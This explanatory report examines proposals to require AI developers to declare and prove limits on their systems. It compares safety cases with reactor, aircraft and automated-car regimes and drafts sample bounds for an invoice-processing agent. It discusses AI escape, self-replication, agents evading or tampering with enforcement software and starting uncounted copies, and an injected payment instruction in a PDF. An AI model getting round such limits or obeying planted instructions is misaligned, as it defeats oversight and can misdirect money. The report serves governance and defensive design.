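# Requirements that AI developers declare and demonstrate limits on what their systems can do

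## What a ban on unbounded AI would require

The proposed ban on unbounded AI would prohibit building or running an AI system unless someone can justify the claim that it will stay within stated limits. The developer would carry the burden of proof, so a system without such a justification would be illegal even if no one had shown that it was dangerous. Supporters have in mind the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write software, draft a contract or discuss chemistry without separate training for each, and the more capable successors that companies are trying to build. They fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe that its makers neither intended nor could stop.

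### Where the proposal comes from

The condition "no unbounded AIs" comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan published in October 2024 by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. In the plan's first phase, countries would immediately pass laws meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across the board) for 20 years. This phase sets four conditions: no AI that improves other AIs, no AI that can break out of its environment, no unbounded AI, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems from becoming superhuman at general tasks.

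Three of these conditions concern what a machine is or does. An engineer could in principle examine a system and find that it had helped to build its own successor. Unboundedness depends instead on whether a system has a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. ControlAI's later brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern" and would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system without one. One of two identical systems could therefore be banned and the other allowed, because only one developer had a good argument.

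ControlAI wrote the brief in two editions with different wording. The edition for British lawmakers would ban systems for which "a robust safety case cannot be made regarding capabilities of concern". A regulator can easily check whether a safety case exists by asking for it. It is much harder to establish that none could be made, since one failed attempt does not prove that the next will fail. The British edition also omits the phrase "won't use", and its replacement wording leaves open whether the developer must show that the AI lacks the capabilities or only that it will not use them.

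Neither edition gives a complete list of the capabilities of concern. Both name unauthorised replication, escape from an environment and autonomous self-improvement as examples of dangerous capabilities, and both leave the definitions to a new board with the power to order shutdowns. In the international edition, a developer who breaks the prohibitions can lose its licences, have its systems deleted by the regulator and face criminal prosecution. A developer facing these penalties would want to know in advance which capabilities are covered.

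The bills that reached legislators in September 2026 start from superintelligence instead. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the UK and would monitor and restrict its precursors. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present it on 8 September, according to MLex (2026). It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. An American bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A summary of that bill cited by MeriTalk defines a superintelligence as a system that equals or outperforms people at a wide variety of mental tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

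The American definition concerns the system itself, which testers could run, modify, and observe. But a ban on superintelligence also needs a way to tell during development that a system will not end up meeting the definition. A boundedness requirement is one way to do this, so the idea remains relevant to bills that target superintelligence rather than unbounded AI.

### Models, systems and what they can do

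Much of the disagreement about bounds comes from loose use of a few words. A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the software, tools, permissions and human oversight around it. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Developers can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving its model a new scaffold, and the model can then do things it could not do before, without retraining.

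The EU's AI Act shows the trouble that follows when a law covers both AI models and AI systems without saying which rules apply to which. The Act treats a model as a component and a system as the thing that people deploy. Its drafters defined a "serious incident" for systems, then added rules for models that rely on the same definition. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, calls this remarkable. Of the four kinds of harm in the definition (to people, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, and to property or the environment), only the last plausibly fits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. A ban on unbounded AI would need to settle early whether the bounds apply to the model or the system.

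The other distinction is between capability and behaviour. A system's capabilities are what it can do if someone pushes it to, and its behaviour is what it does in practice. A model that declines to write malware for nearly every user who asks may still be capable of writing it. Its behaviour is weak evidence about its capabilities, because a clever user, a new scaffold or a little further training can bring out abilities that ordinary use never showed.

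### Three tests under one name

People use "unbounded" to mean different things. The test in ControlAI's international brief is whether there is a good argument that the AI will not use certain capabilities. This test concerns behaviour, and a developer could pass it in several ways. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the available arguments into four types. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause the harm (an inability argument), that control measures would prevent the harm, that the system is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Only the inability argument depends on the system lacking a capability.

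Researchers at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, set a stricter standard in early 2025 in *Bounded AI might be viable*. They call an AI unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out its ability to cause a catastrophe. A system that could cause a catastrophe but reliably chooses not to would be unbounded. So would a harmless system that nobody understood well enough to justify such a limit. Both this definition and ControlAI's depend on what people can justify, so a system's status can change when the science improves, even if its weights (the numbers that training has fixed inside the network) stay the same.

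Under the Convergence definition, a bounded AI can have large effects only inside a chosen domain, and even there its effects are constrained to prevent serious damage. The essay pairs boundedness with interruptibility, which means that people can notice a dangerous development and stop it in time. Each system's specification states how far its effects are bounded and how far people can interrupt them, separately for inside and outside the domain. A system is bounded if its specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The less certain people are about the limits on a system's effects, the stronger the assurance must be that they can interrupt it.

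A precursor to the idea is "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky described in 2012 as an AI that answers questions and recommends actions while a human decides whether to take them. Critics replied that acting often helps achieve goals, so a sufficiently intelligent tool with goals of its own would have reason to become an agent. The Convergence researchers partly answer this objection by letting a bounded AI act, but only within a narrow domain. They offer AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an existing example of a useful system that will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

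They also concede that a narrow domain is not always safe. They call a domain high-risk if the capabilities that bring large benefits in it are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and their examples include medical research and software for life-critical systems. They rule out even bounded AI in domains that people understand poorly and where the possible damage is large, such as automated research on AI safety, apart from subtasks that people can reliably oversee.

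The third meaning is the most concrete. The Convergence researchers suggest that the law could require specifications for high-risk applications, covering the limits on a system's capabilities, its domain, the domain's boundary, and the means of keeping the system from crossing that boundary. A general rule like this would require a developer to write down, before building or using a system, which tasks it may perform, which inputs it may receive, which resources (computing power, money, time) it may consume and which environment it may reach. These limits are the system's bounds, and the document listing them is a declaration. The developer would then have to show that the system cannot exceed them. Under this declaration test, a system is unbounded if it has no declaration or if it can exceed the declared limits.

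The same system can pass one test and fail another. A small, weak language model that chats about anything passes the ceiling test because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it fails the declaration test because nobody can list everything it will talk about. A program that only designs new viruses could have an exemplary declaration and still fail the ceiling test. A highly capable model under close guard might pass the argument test because of its guards, but it would pass the ceiling test only if it could not defeat them.

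Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of the most capable people. The institute uses this description to sort systems into risk tiers, counting how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. AlphaFold is more intelligent than any human at its one task, but it is neither autonomous nor general, so it scores 1 and belongs in Risk Tier 1. Similarly, a bot that bids in auctions has only autonomy to a high degree, and a small language model has only generality.

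The tiers do not establish whether a system is bounded, because a score of 2 specifies no checkable limit. They are useful for deciding which systems deserve the heavier burden of proof. They also have a weakness that the ceiling test avoids. The virus designer would score 1, the same as AlphaFold, because the score counts broad properties and does not reflect what a narrow skill is for.

### A customer-service chatbot under each test

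Suppose an airline's website has a chatbot that runs on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), which the airline rents from an AI company. The airline's software lets the chatbot look up a booking, change a flight and refund up to €200. Staff handle larger refunds.

The airline can make a fairly good case under the argument test. The model may know a good deal about breaking into computers, but the refund tool accepts only an amount and a booking number, and staff review the logs. The argument must also cover what the model says. If the model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a persistent customer might get it to do so in the airline's chat window, so the airline also needs filters or evidence that the model reliably refuses.

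The AI company has a harder task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers companies that make such models but not firms that build products on them, counts designing, training and fine-tuning a system, and adding safeguards to it, as "development". If ControlAI's ban on developing a system without a safety case follows that usage, the AI company would need its argument before the model exists and before the airline is a customer. It couldn't rely on the refund cap, and would have to argue about every possible customer at once, including those who will give the model far more than three tools.

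The ceiling test depends less on how well the chatbot behaves than on what it could do under pressure. The airline's restrictions still count, because *Bounded AI might be viable* is concerned with the effects of the whole system, not the model alone. But they count only if the model is too weak, in the relevant ways, to get round them. The three tools and the €200 cap amount to a justified ceiling if the model is poor at hacking and at manipulating staff. If it is very good at both, someone has to show that the software around it would hold. The same chatbot might therefore pass with last year's model and fail with this year's, without customers noticing any difference.

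For the declaration test, the airline has to list the system's limits. Resources and environment are easy to limit with a spending cap, a maximum conversation length, and access to three internal tools but not the open internet. Ordinary software can enforce all of these limits, whatever the model produces. Inputs are harder, because "typed messages from customers" covers everything that a person can type. Tasks are harder still. If the airline declares "questions about bookings", some customer will soon get the chatbot to write a poem, which exceeds the declaration without harming anyone. A broader entry, such as "any request that customers make in writing", would limit nothing.

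On the Future of Life Institute's count, the airline could argue for a low score because staff handle anything large and the chatbot deals only with flights. A critic could reply that the underlying model is both general and highly competent, so it scores two. If the airline later lets the system rebook thousands of stranded passengers overnight with nobody watching, autonomy starts to count as well.

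### What a legislator would have to settle

A ban would first have to specify what developers must declare. ControlAI proposes a set of capabilities of concern, which a regulator's board would define. A declaration of a system's tasks, inputs, resources and environment would be a different document. Judging by the chatbot example, some of its entries would be easy to write and enforce, while others would be nearly empty.

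A ban would also need to specify what counts as showing that the declared limits hold. Early proposals offered little detail on this. *Safety Cases* calls one of them vague for asking only that evidence be "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", and it cites a California bill that would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" excluding hazardous capabilities. *Affirmative safety* (2024) is more specific. It proposes that a regulator set thresholds for certain risks and that the developer present evidence that its activities keep the risks below them. This standard leaves open which tests, proofs or outside restrictions could show that a general-purpose model meets it, and the answer may differ for a refund cap and for a claim that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

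What the rule would forbid depends on which test the regulator applies and how strictly. A lenient regulator who applied the argument test could approve the airline's chatbot and most products like it. A strict one who applied the ceiling test to models might approve AlphaFold and refuse every frontier model, unless, as the Convergence researchers conjecture, systems can be capable enough to deliver most of the benefits and still too limited to cause a catastrophe. The declaration test poses a more basic difficulty for general-purpose models, because companies build them so that nobody has to list their uses in advance.

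## How reactors, aircraft and automated cars are held to declared limits

Regulators already hold some dangerous machines to limits written down in advance. An American nuclear plant's licence lists the pressures and temperatures the plant may not exceed. Airbus builds airliners whose computers stop the pilot from banking too steeply, and makers of automated cars state the roads and weather in which the cars can drive themselves. The regimes differ in who sets the limit and what happens when a machine reaches it. All have failed at times, for reasons that would also matter to a rule for AI.

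### Reactors: limits in the operating licence

The federal rule *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36, eCFR) requires a company that applies to run a reactor to propose its own limits and summarise the reasons for them. The limits must come from the plant's safety analysis, in which engineers calculate how the plant would behave in the accidents it must be able to withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can add its own limits, and the approved list becomes part of the licence, so the plant may run only under conditions for which engineers have shown it to be safe. In an example from NRC training material, if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications will impose a limit of 1,325.

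The most serious entries are the safety limits, which restrict quantities such as coolant pressure and fuel temperature to protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, a 2021 template that each plant adapts, sets the coolant pressure limit at 2,735 pounds per square inch. If pressure exceeds that limit while the reactor is running, operators have one hour to bring it back down and stop the chain reaction. The company must then report to the NRC, find the cause, and get the NRC's permission before it restarts the reactor.

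The rule also requires automatic protective devices, and the company must choose their settings so that they correct an abnormal situation before the plant reaches a safety limit. If the company finds that the automatic system is not working properly, it must act, which may mean shutting down the reactor.

The rule's limiting conditions for operation state the minimum working equipment a plant needs to keep running. A plant can breach one because a backup pump has broken, even if every pressure and temperature is normal. The rule requires one for instruments that detect damage to the coolant system, for the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, for equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident, and for anything else that experience or risk calculations have shown to matter for public safety. The newer Part 53 rules in the eCFR keep these conditions and also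 require limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor.

### A broken pump, hour by hour

The Westinghouse template requires two working trains of emergency core cooling whenever the reactor is running, starting up or in hot standby (chain reaction stopped, coolant still hot). A train is a set of pumps, valves and pipes that can cool the core on its own after an accident. The plant needs two because the specifications aim to preserve the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still work after any one part of it fails. The NRC explained in a letter to plant operators that this is why the limiting conditions generally require all the redundant components to be operable.

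Suppose operators discover at 08:00 on Monday that a pump in one train will not start. They have 72 hours to repair it, and the plant can stay at full power in the meantime. If the pump still does not work at 08:00 on Thursday, they must have the reactor in hot standby by 14:00 and in hot shutdown, a cooler state, by 20:00. The template also lets a plant with an approved risk-calculation programme calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days.

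Operators must respond faster if the two trains together cannot deliver the flow of one healthy train. They then have an hour to begin shutting down, and must reach hot standby within 7 hours and hot shutdown within 13. The same sequence applies whenever a plant fails a limiting condition and its specifications give no instructions for the situation. Because the default is to shut down, the people who write the specifications do not have to foresee every combination of faults.

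The rule also requires regular tests, called surveillance requirements, to show that the plant meets these conditions. In the template, operators check the position of the cooling system's valves every 31 days and confirm every 18 months that its pumps start automatically. Missing a test counts as failing the condition, although operators who discover the lapse usually get at least a day to run the test if they expect the equipment to pass. The plant carries the burden of proof, much as developers would under a ban on unbounded AI, and equipment not tested in time eventually counts as broken.

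One entry in the template requires operators to compare the core's measured reactivity (how far it is from a steady chain reaction) with the value engineers predicted. If the two differ by more than one percentage point, the company has seven days to re-examine the core design and safety analysis and conclude that the reactor can safely keep running. Otherwise the reactor must shut down. Every other limit depends on the safety analysis, so a mismatch casts doubt on all of them.

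### How reactor limits have failed

The template's own text describes a loophole. If different pieces of equipment fail in turn, a plant could move from one 72-hour allowance to another and run indefinitely without meeting the full condition. Plants must add administrative controls to prevent this.

A limit can also fail because operators measure the wrong thing. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid leaking from the coolant system had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at one spot, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the coolant. The plant's specifications prohibited any leak through the walls that contain the coolant. But operators tracked the overall rate of unexplained leakage, which had stayed below its own separate limit.

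The weakness at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was in the analysis behind the limits. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically, as they should have. The tsunami that followed was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and it flooded the emergency generators that powered the cooling. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Serious problems persisted while companies complied with the formal procedures.

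Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) write in *Fission for Algorithms* that the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which introduced the calculation of accident probabilities to nuclear regulation, overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. They also argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to reconsider long-standing assumptions about radiation risk. The strictness of a declared limit depends on how strictly the regulator judges the analysis behind it.

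### Airliners: limits in the flight computer

On an Airbus airliner such as the A320 or A330, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers determine how far the control surfaces move. In normal operation, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it flies safely. Airbus chooses most of the limits, and aviation regulators approve them when they certify the aircraft. Regulators also set minimum structural strength and maximum failure rates.

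Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which people on board feel as a multiple of gravity (g). With the flaps retracted, the computers keep it between −1 and +2.5 g. The upper limit matches the minimum load factor that certification rules require the structure of a large airliner to withstand in manoeuvres. With the flaps extended, the range narrows to between 0 and 2 g.

The computers also limit the bank angle to 67 degrees. An aircraft that turns without losing altitude needs a load factor of 1/cos(bank angle), which is about 2.56 at 67 degrees. Banking more steeply would serve little purpose, because the aircraft could not hold its altitude without exceeding the load limit. If the pilot lets go of the stick at a bank angle of more than 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33.

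Angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, matters most for avoiding a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift. As the aircraft nears its maximum angle, the computers start treating the stick as a request for an angle of attack instead of a load factor. Even with the stick fully back, the aircraft will not exceed the maximum. The computers can also apply full thrust. On the Boeing 777, the controls instead grow heavier near a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can go past it.

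Two accidents involving the A330 show how much these protections depend on the sensors. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris met ice crystals that blocked its airspeed probes. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a backup mode without stall protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

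The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, described another problem in its 2012 final report. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and without those readings the stall warning stopped, just when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed readings recovered and the warning sounded again.

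On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers filtered out such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds after each one. The filter failed when another spike was present as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then reacted as though the aircraft was close to stalling and pushed the nose down, throwing people against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

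Australian investigators reported that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The flaw had gone undetected through years of reliable service because it appeared only when two spikes arrived a specific interval apart. Airbus redesigned the filter.

Anyone who declares a limit also needs to declare what will happen when the measurement fails. On Flight 447 the computers withdrew the protection, and on Flight 72 they enforced it on false data. The rule for reactors is simpler. Their specifications treat key instruments as required equipment, and a plant that cannot repair them must eventually shut down, which an aircraft over the ocean cannot do.

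### The X-62A: learned controllers behind fixed limits

Airbus's flight computers follow rules that its engineers wrote. A controller built with machine learning is harder to verify because nobody writes its rules, and aviation regulators are still working out how to certify one. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has nonetheless let such controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet that it uses for experiments.

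A system of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s protects the jet by monitoring more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that when the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Engineers left the trips unchanged in 2022, when they upgraded the aircraft's computers to run machine-learning models. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described the controllers as "completely unproven robots", yet the school classed every test as low risk, or no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The programme led to a live dogfight between an AI and a human pilot in September 2023.

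The school relied on the trips to keep the aircraft safe whatever the controllers did, so it did not have to show that the controllers would always behave well. But a trip ends the experiment, because the controller loses all authority at once. Gray called the experience "disconcerting", since for a moment the aircraft still seems to be in trouble.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler method, based on control barrier functions, on the same jet. A control barrier function h(x) measures how much margin remains when the aircraft is in state x (its position, altitude, angles and so on). It is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. For an altitude floor, h is the current altitude minus the minimum altitude.

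In the standard version, the controller may choose only commands that satisfy the following condition, where α is a positive constant:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The closer the margin h is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. So h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative if the aircraft started inside its limits.

This condition is hard to satisfy for a real aircraft, which cannot turn or climb infinitely fast. A jet heading straight down one metre above its altitude floor is still inside its limits, but no command can save it. The researchers therefore defined a smaller safe set, made up of the states from which a fixed backup manoeuvre would work. For the full F-16 tests, the manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. While the aircraft flies, the software repeatedly simulates the manoeuvre for the next T seconds and calculates

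h_I(x) = the smaller of (a) the lowest value of h during the simulated manoeuvre, and (b) the value of h_b at its end,

where h_b measures whether the aircraft has reached a state in which the backup controller can keep it safe from then on. The aircraft is in its safe set as long as h_I(x) ≥ 0.

The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is λ = e^(−β·h_I) when the margin h_I is positive and 1 when it is zero or negative, where β sets how abruptly the software steps in. If β were 1, a margin of 3 would give the backup about 5% of the control, and a margin of zero would give it all. The researchers cite a theorem that an aircraft that starts in the safe set never leaves it under this mixture of commands. Neither the condition nor the theorem depends on whether a person or a neural network gives the commands mixed with the backup's.

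The team flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. The limits were an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, and a geofence, a line on the map that the jet must not cross. Pilots tried to break them. In one test the pilot flew towards the geofence and, once the software had turned the aircraft parallel to it, kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds. The jet did not cross the line and stayed within its altitude limits.

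The load factor sometimes exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software had capped the commands, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. That model treats the jet as a point mass, ignores wind, and sets the angle of attack to zero. The theorem guarantees safety for the model, and the guarantee applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that it behaves like the model. The researchers argue that a margin on the commands or a better model would remove the overshoots. They also noticed that the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and that the software sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

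Human pilots flew all 14 test points, so the tests are not direct evidence about learned controllers. The lead author runs 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology. Even so, the tests are unusually good evidence for a declared limit, because the pilots tried to violate it and the results include the small violations.

### Cars: a declaration of roads and weather

The operational design domain of an automated car is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to drive itself. The manufacturer defines this domain, which can cover types of road, geographical areas, speeds, weather and time of day. Valiaveedu (2026) notes in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is particularly concerned with how manufacturers define and bound the domain and how the car responds when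 it leaves the domain.

What happens when a car leaves its domain depends on its level of automation. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to bring itself to a safe condition, for example by pulling over. A car that drives itself only on motorways can ask its driver to take over. With driver assistance, the most common kind of automation, the driver supervises all the time, and the stated domain may only be advice in the manual.

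Tesla set limits on the use of Autopilot that its cars did not fully enforce. The manual told drivers to use Autosteer, its lane-steering feature, on controlled-access highways and to stay fully attentive. But drivers could switch it on elsewhere, and the cars' checks on their attention were weak. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the cars' controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more alerts and checks.

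When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued in updated cars and drivers could opt out of some of the changes. Tesla had some means of enforcing its declared limit, since its cars could determine their position and monitor the road with cameras, but for years it left enforcement to the driver.

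Other rules require the car itself to enforce the limit. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, adopted in 2020, requires that drivers be able to activate the system only on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. When these conditions are about to end, the car must signal the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it must slow down and stop. The regulation first capped speed at 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h.

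California's 2018 rules for driverless cars on public roads required manufacturers to certify that a vehicle could not drive itself outside the operating conditions they had disclosed. Federal guidance from 2017 also asked companies to define these conditions, but compliance was voluntary. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind an authorised self-driving car responsible for how it drives, and the government planned to bring the scheme into effect in 2027.

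### Which of these features an AI agent's limits have

In the reactor and aircraft regimes, engineers can express the limits in a manageable number of measurable quantities. The X-62A has about 200, and the model behind its guardrails tracks only eight. Engineers also have a physical model that predicts how those quantities will change, and reaching a limit triggers an automatic or mandatory response. Automated cars have these features to a lesser degree. A regulator can easily check a car's speed or location, but deciding what counts as "light rain" or "a well-marked road" takes judgement, and no equation predicts what other drivers will do.

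An AI agent's limits vary widely in how far they have these features. The table applies the same questions to limits a developer might declare for an agent like the airline's chatbot.

| Declared limit | Can software measure it? | Can anyone predict a breach? | Is an automatic response possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, computing power or running time | Yes, with a counter | Yes, by checking the cost of the next step | Yes, by refusing the step |
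| Tools, files and websites it may reach | Yes, for each request that passes through the software | Yes, if the software checks requests before they take effect | Yes, by blocking the request |
| Tasks it may perform | Only by classifying requests, with errors | Not reliably | Yes, but it depends on the classification |
| Dangerous information it must not give out | Only partly, since harm depends on the reader and on earlier answers | Not reliably | Yes, for the answers that a filter catches |
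| Effects on people and organisations outside the system | Rarely, and often too late | No | Only before the action |

The first two limits hold whatever the model does, much as the X-62A's safety trips work whatever its learned controllers do. Most of the dangers that worry supporters of a ban fall under the other three. Nobody has a formula that calculates, from an agent's current state, how close it is to helping someone build a weapon. Without one, there is no equivalent of h(x) ≥ 0, so the theorem behind the jet's guardrails can't be applied.

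Valiaveedu, a researcher at MIT, suggests applying the nuclear idea of operability to AI, meaning that a system meets explicit requirements for its inputs and outputs. In one of his examples, ventilation software must switch on a fan when a sensor reads above 70 degrees. For neural networks, he proposes estimating how often the system fails within each band of input, such as 70 to 72 degrees. This could work for a network that reads a thermometer, but it is much less promising for an agent that reads emails and web pages, because they do not fall into a short list of bands. His other suggestion, a simpler deterministic system that runs alongside the AI and takes over when risk rises, best suits the first two rows of the table.

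Unlike a reactor, a capable agent may also fail by finding a way around a limit or by interfering with the software that enforces it. The pilots who tried to defeat the X-62A's guardrails posed a more similar challenge, but they could use only the flight controls and were not trying to reprogram the computer.

Stopping an agent is usually easier than stopping an aircraft, but it can still cause harm. If an airline's agent halts while rebooking thousands of passengers, some may have lost their old seats without getting new ones. A declaration would therefore need to describe a safe way to stop, just as reactor specifications require plants to shut down in stages.

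Limiting conditions for operation may be the easiest part of these regimes to apply to AI, because they cover the safeguards and do not require anyone to predict what the AI will do. A rule could require two independent monitors, a working log and a tested shutdown switch. If one monitor failed, the developer would have to repair it within a fixed number of hours or stop the agent. Inspectors could check all of this, even for a general-purpose model whose tasks nobody can list. Compliance would show that the safeguards were working, but the developer would still need separate evidence that they were strong enough.

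## What a declaration of bounds would contain

A declaration of bounds has four fields: tasks, inputs, resources and environment. It is broader than an automated car's operational design domain, which covers only driving conditions. For the rule to work, someone who does not trust the developer must be able to tell from the records whether the system crossed a limit.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes objective rules from rules that need interpretation. "Never send money to account 183509" is objective because a program can check it, unlike "Never send money to people I don't like". In the paper's scheme, the company that provides an agent puts down a deposit behind each promise and loses part of it if the agent breaks the promise. To settle a claim, a short program takes the record of what the agent did and a few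 settings, such as a list of approved recipients, and returns "satisfied" or "violated". The same record and settings always give the same answer. An entry in a declaration is precise enough if someone could write such a program for it.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a furniture manufacturer buys from 140 suppliers and receives about 70 invoices each working day. It builds an agent on a rented frontier model to read the invoices, match them to orders and draft payments. Three clerks check the drafts and release the money through the bank's website, where the agent has no login. Most of the limits in this invented example are types that Hua and colleagues built into their checker, such as approved payees, payment caps and maximum numbers of actions.

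| Field | Declared limit | Wording too vague to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Read eight fields from an invoice (supplier number, invoice number, date, order number, items, tax, total, bank account); match it to an order; then either draft one payment or refer it to the clerks | "Assist with accounts payable" |
| Inputs | PDF files of up to 10 pages, sent from the email addresses on file for the 140 suppliers; the company's order, delivery and supplier records | "Relevant business documents" |
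| Money | €10,000 per draft and €100,000 of drafts a day; payment only to the bank account on file; total drafts against an order no more than 2% or €50 above its value, whichever is less | "Reasonable amounts" |
| Computing power | 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and 30 tool calls per invoice; €50 of model fees a day | "No excessive use" |
| Time | 5 minutes per invoice; 07:00 to 19:00, Monday to Friday | "As long as necessary" |
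| Copies | 4 at once, which only the company's scheduling program can start | "Scaled to demand" |
| Networks | The mail server, the accounting server and the model provider's server | "No unsafe websites" |
| Files | May read the inputs above; may write only to the list of drafts and the clerks' queue | "Files it needs" |
| Tools | Open an invoice, look up an order and its deliveries, look up a supplier, draft a payment, refer an invoice | "Standard office tools" |
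| People | The three clerks, through their queue, with one of five reason codes and a note of up to 200 characters | "Appropriate staff" |

The reason codes cover a missing order, amounts that differ, bank details that differ, an unreadable file, and a reached limit or unavailable record. Software outside the model logs every tool call in a file that the agent cannot change. When the agent reaches a limit, this software refuses the step and sends the invoice to the clerks. If logging fails, all the copies stop.

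### Tasks and inputs

The task entry works because every invoice must end in one of two ways, and the log shows which. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for writing contracts for companies' agents, recommends this approach, in which the contract lists the acceptable outcomes, including handing the case to a person, and leaves the agent free to choose how to reach them. "Assist with accounts payable" would fail as a task entry because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether it covers emailing a supplier to negotiate a discount.

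A task entry also needs a definition of success. Here an invoice matches an order if the supplier and order numbers agree, the quantities do not exceed what the warehouse has recorded as delivered, and the total stays within the declared margin. Song adds that the agent must treat a search that fails differently from a search that finds nothing. If the delivery database is down, the agent must refer the invoice to the clerks and may not guess whether the goods arrived. An inspector can find a breach by looking for a failed search followed by a draft.

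The input entry reads "sent from the email addresses on file" instead of "sent by a supplier" because a mail log records the sender's address but not who wrote the message. This wording can be checked, but it is weaker, since fraudsters can forge addresses or break into a supplier's mailbox. It also limits only the channel and format, so a two-page PDF from the right address would be permitted even if it contained an instruction to pay a different account. The limit on bank accounts, in another field, has to prevent that payment.

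### Resources

Software can easily count resources, so the main difficulty is defining exactly what it should count. The €100,000 daily limit includes tax, and a draft counts from the moment the agent writes it, even if a clerk later rejects it. Without these definitions, the company and an inspector could calculate different totals from the same log. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the same problem in a sample contract for an agent that books holidays. The contract's €2,000 budget counts commitments, including fees, so a booking reduces the remaining budget before the hotel charges for it.

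The daily limits must also apply to all the copies combined. If each copy had its own limit, four copies could draft €400,000 a day. The rule of one draft per invoice similarly prevents the agent from splitting an €18,000 invoice into two drafts of €9,000.

A limit on how many copies of an agent can run depends on other limits, because an agent that could rent a server might start another copy that the scheduling program never counts. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports on a meeting of 76 experts in December 2025, includes a proposal to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to bar them from large financial or cloud-computing services. No one could enforce the second part without a numerical definition of "large".

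### Environment

Networks and files are easy to declare as lists, but a short list of tools can allow much more than its length suggests. The invoice agent has five tools that each do one thing. If the company added a command line on which the agent could run any program, the list would barely limit the agent. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in their checker, which can require a user to approve the exact command but cannot detect what the command did.

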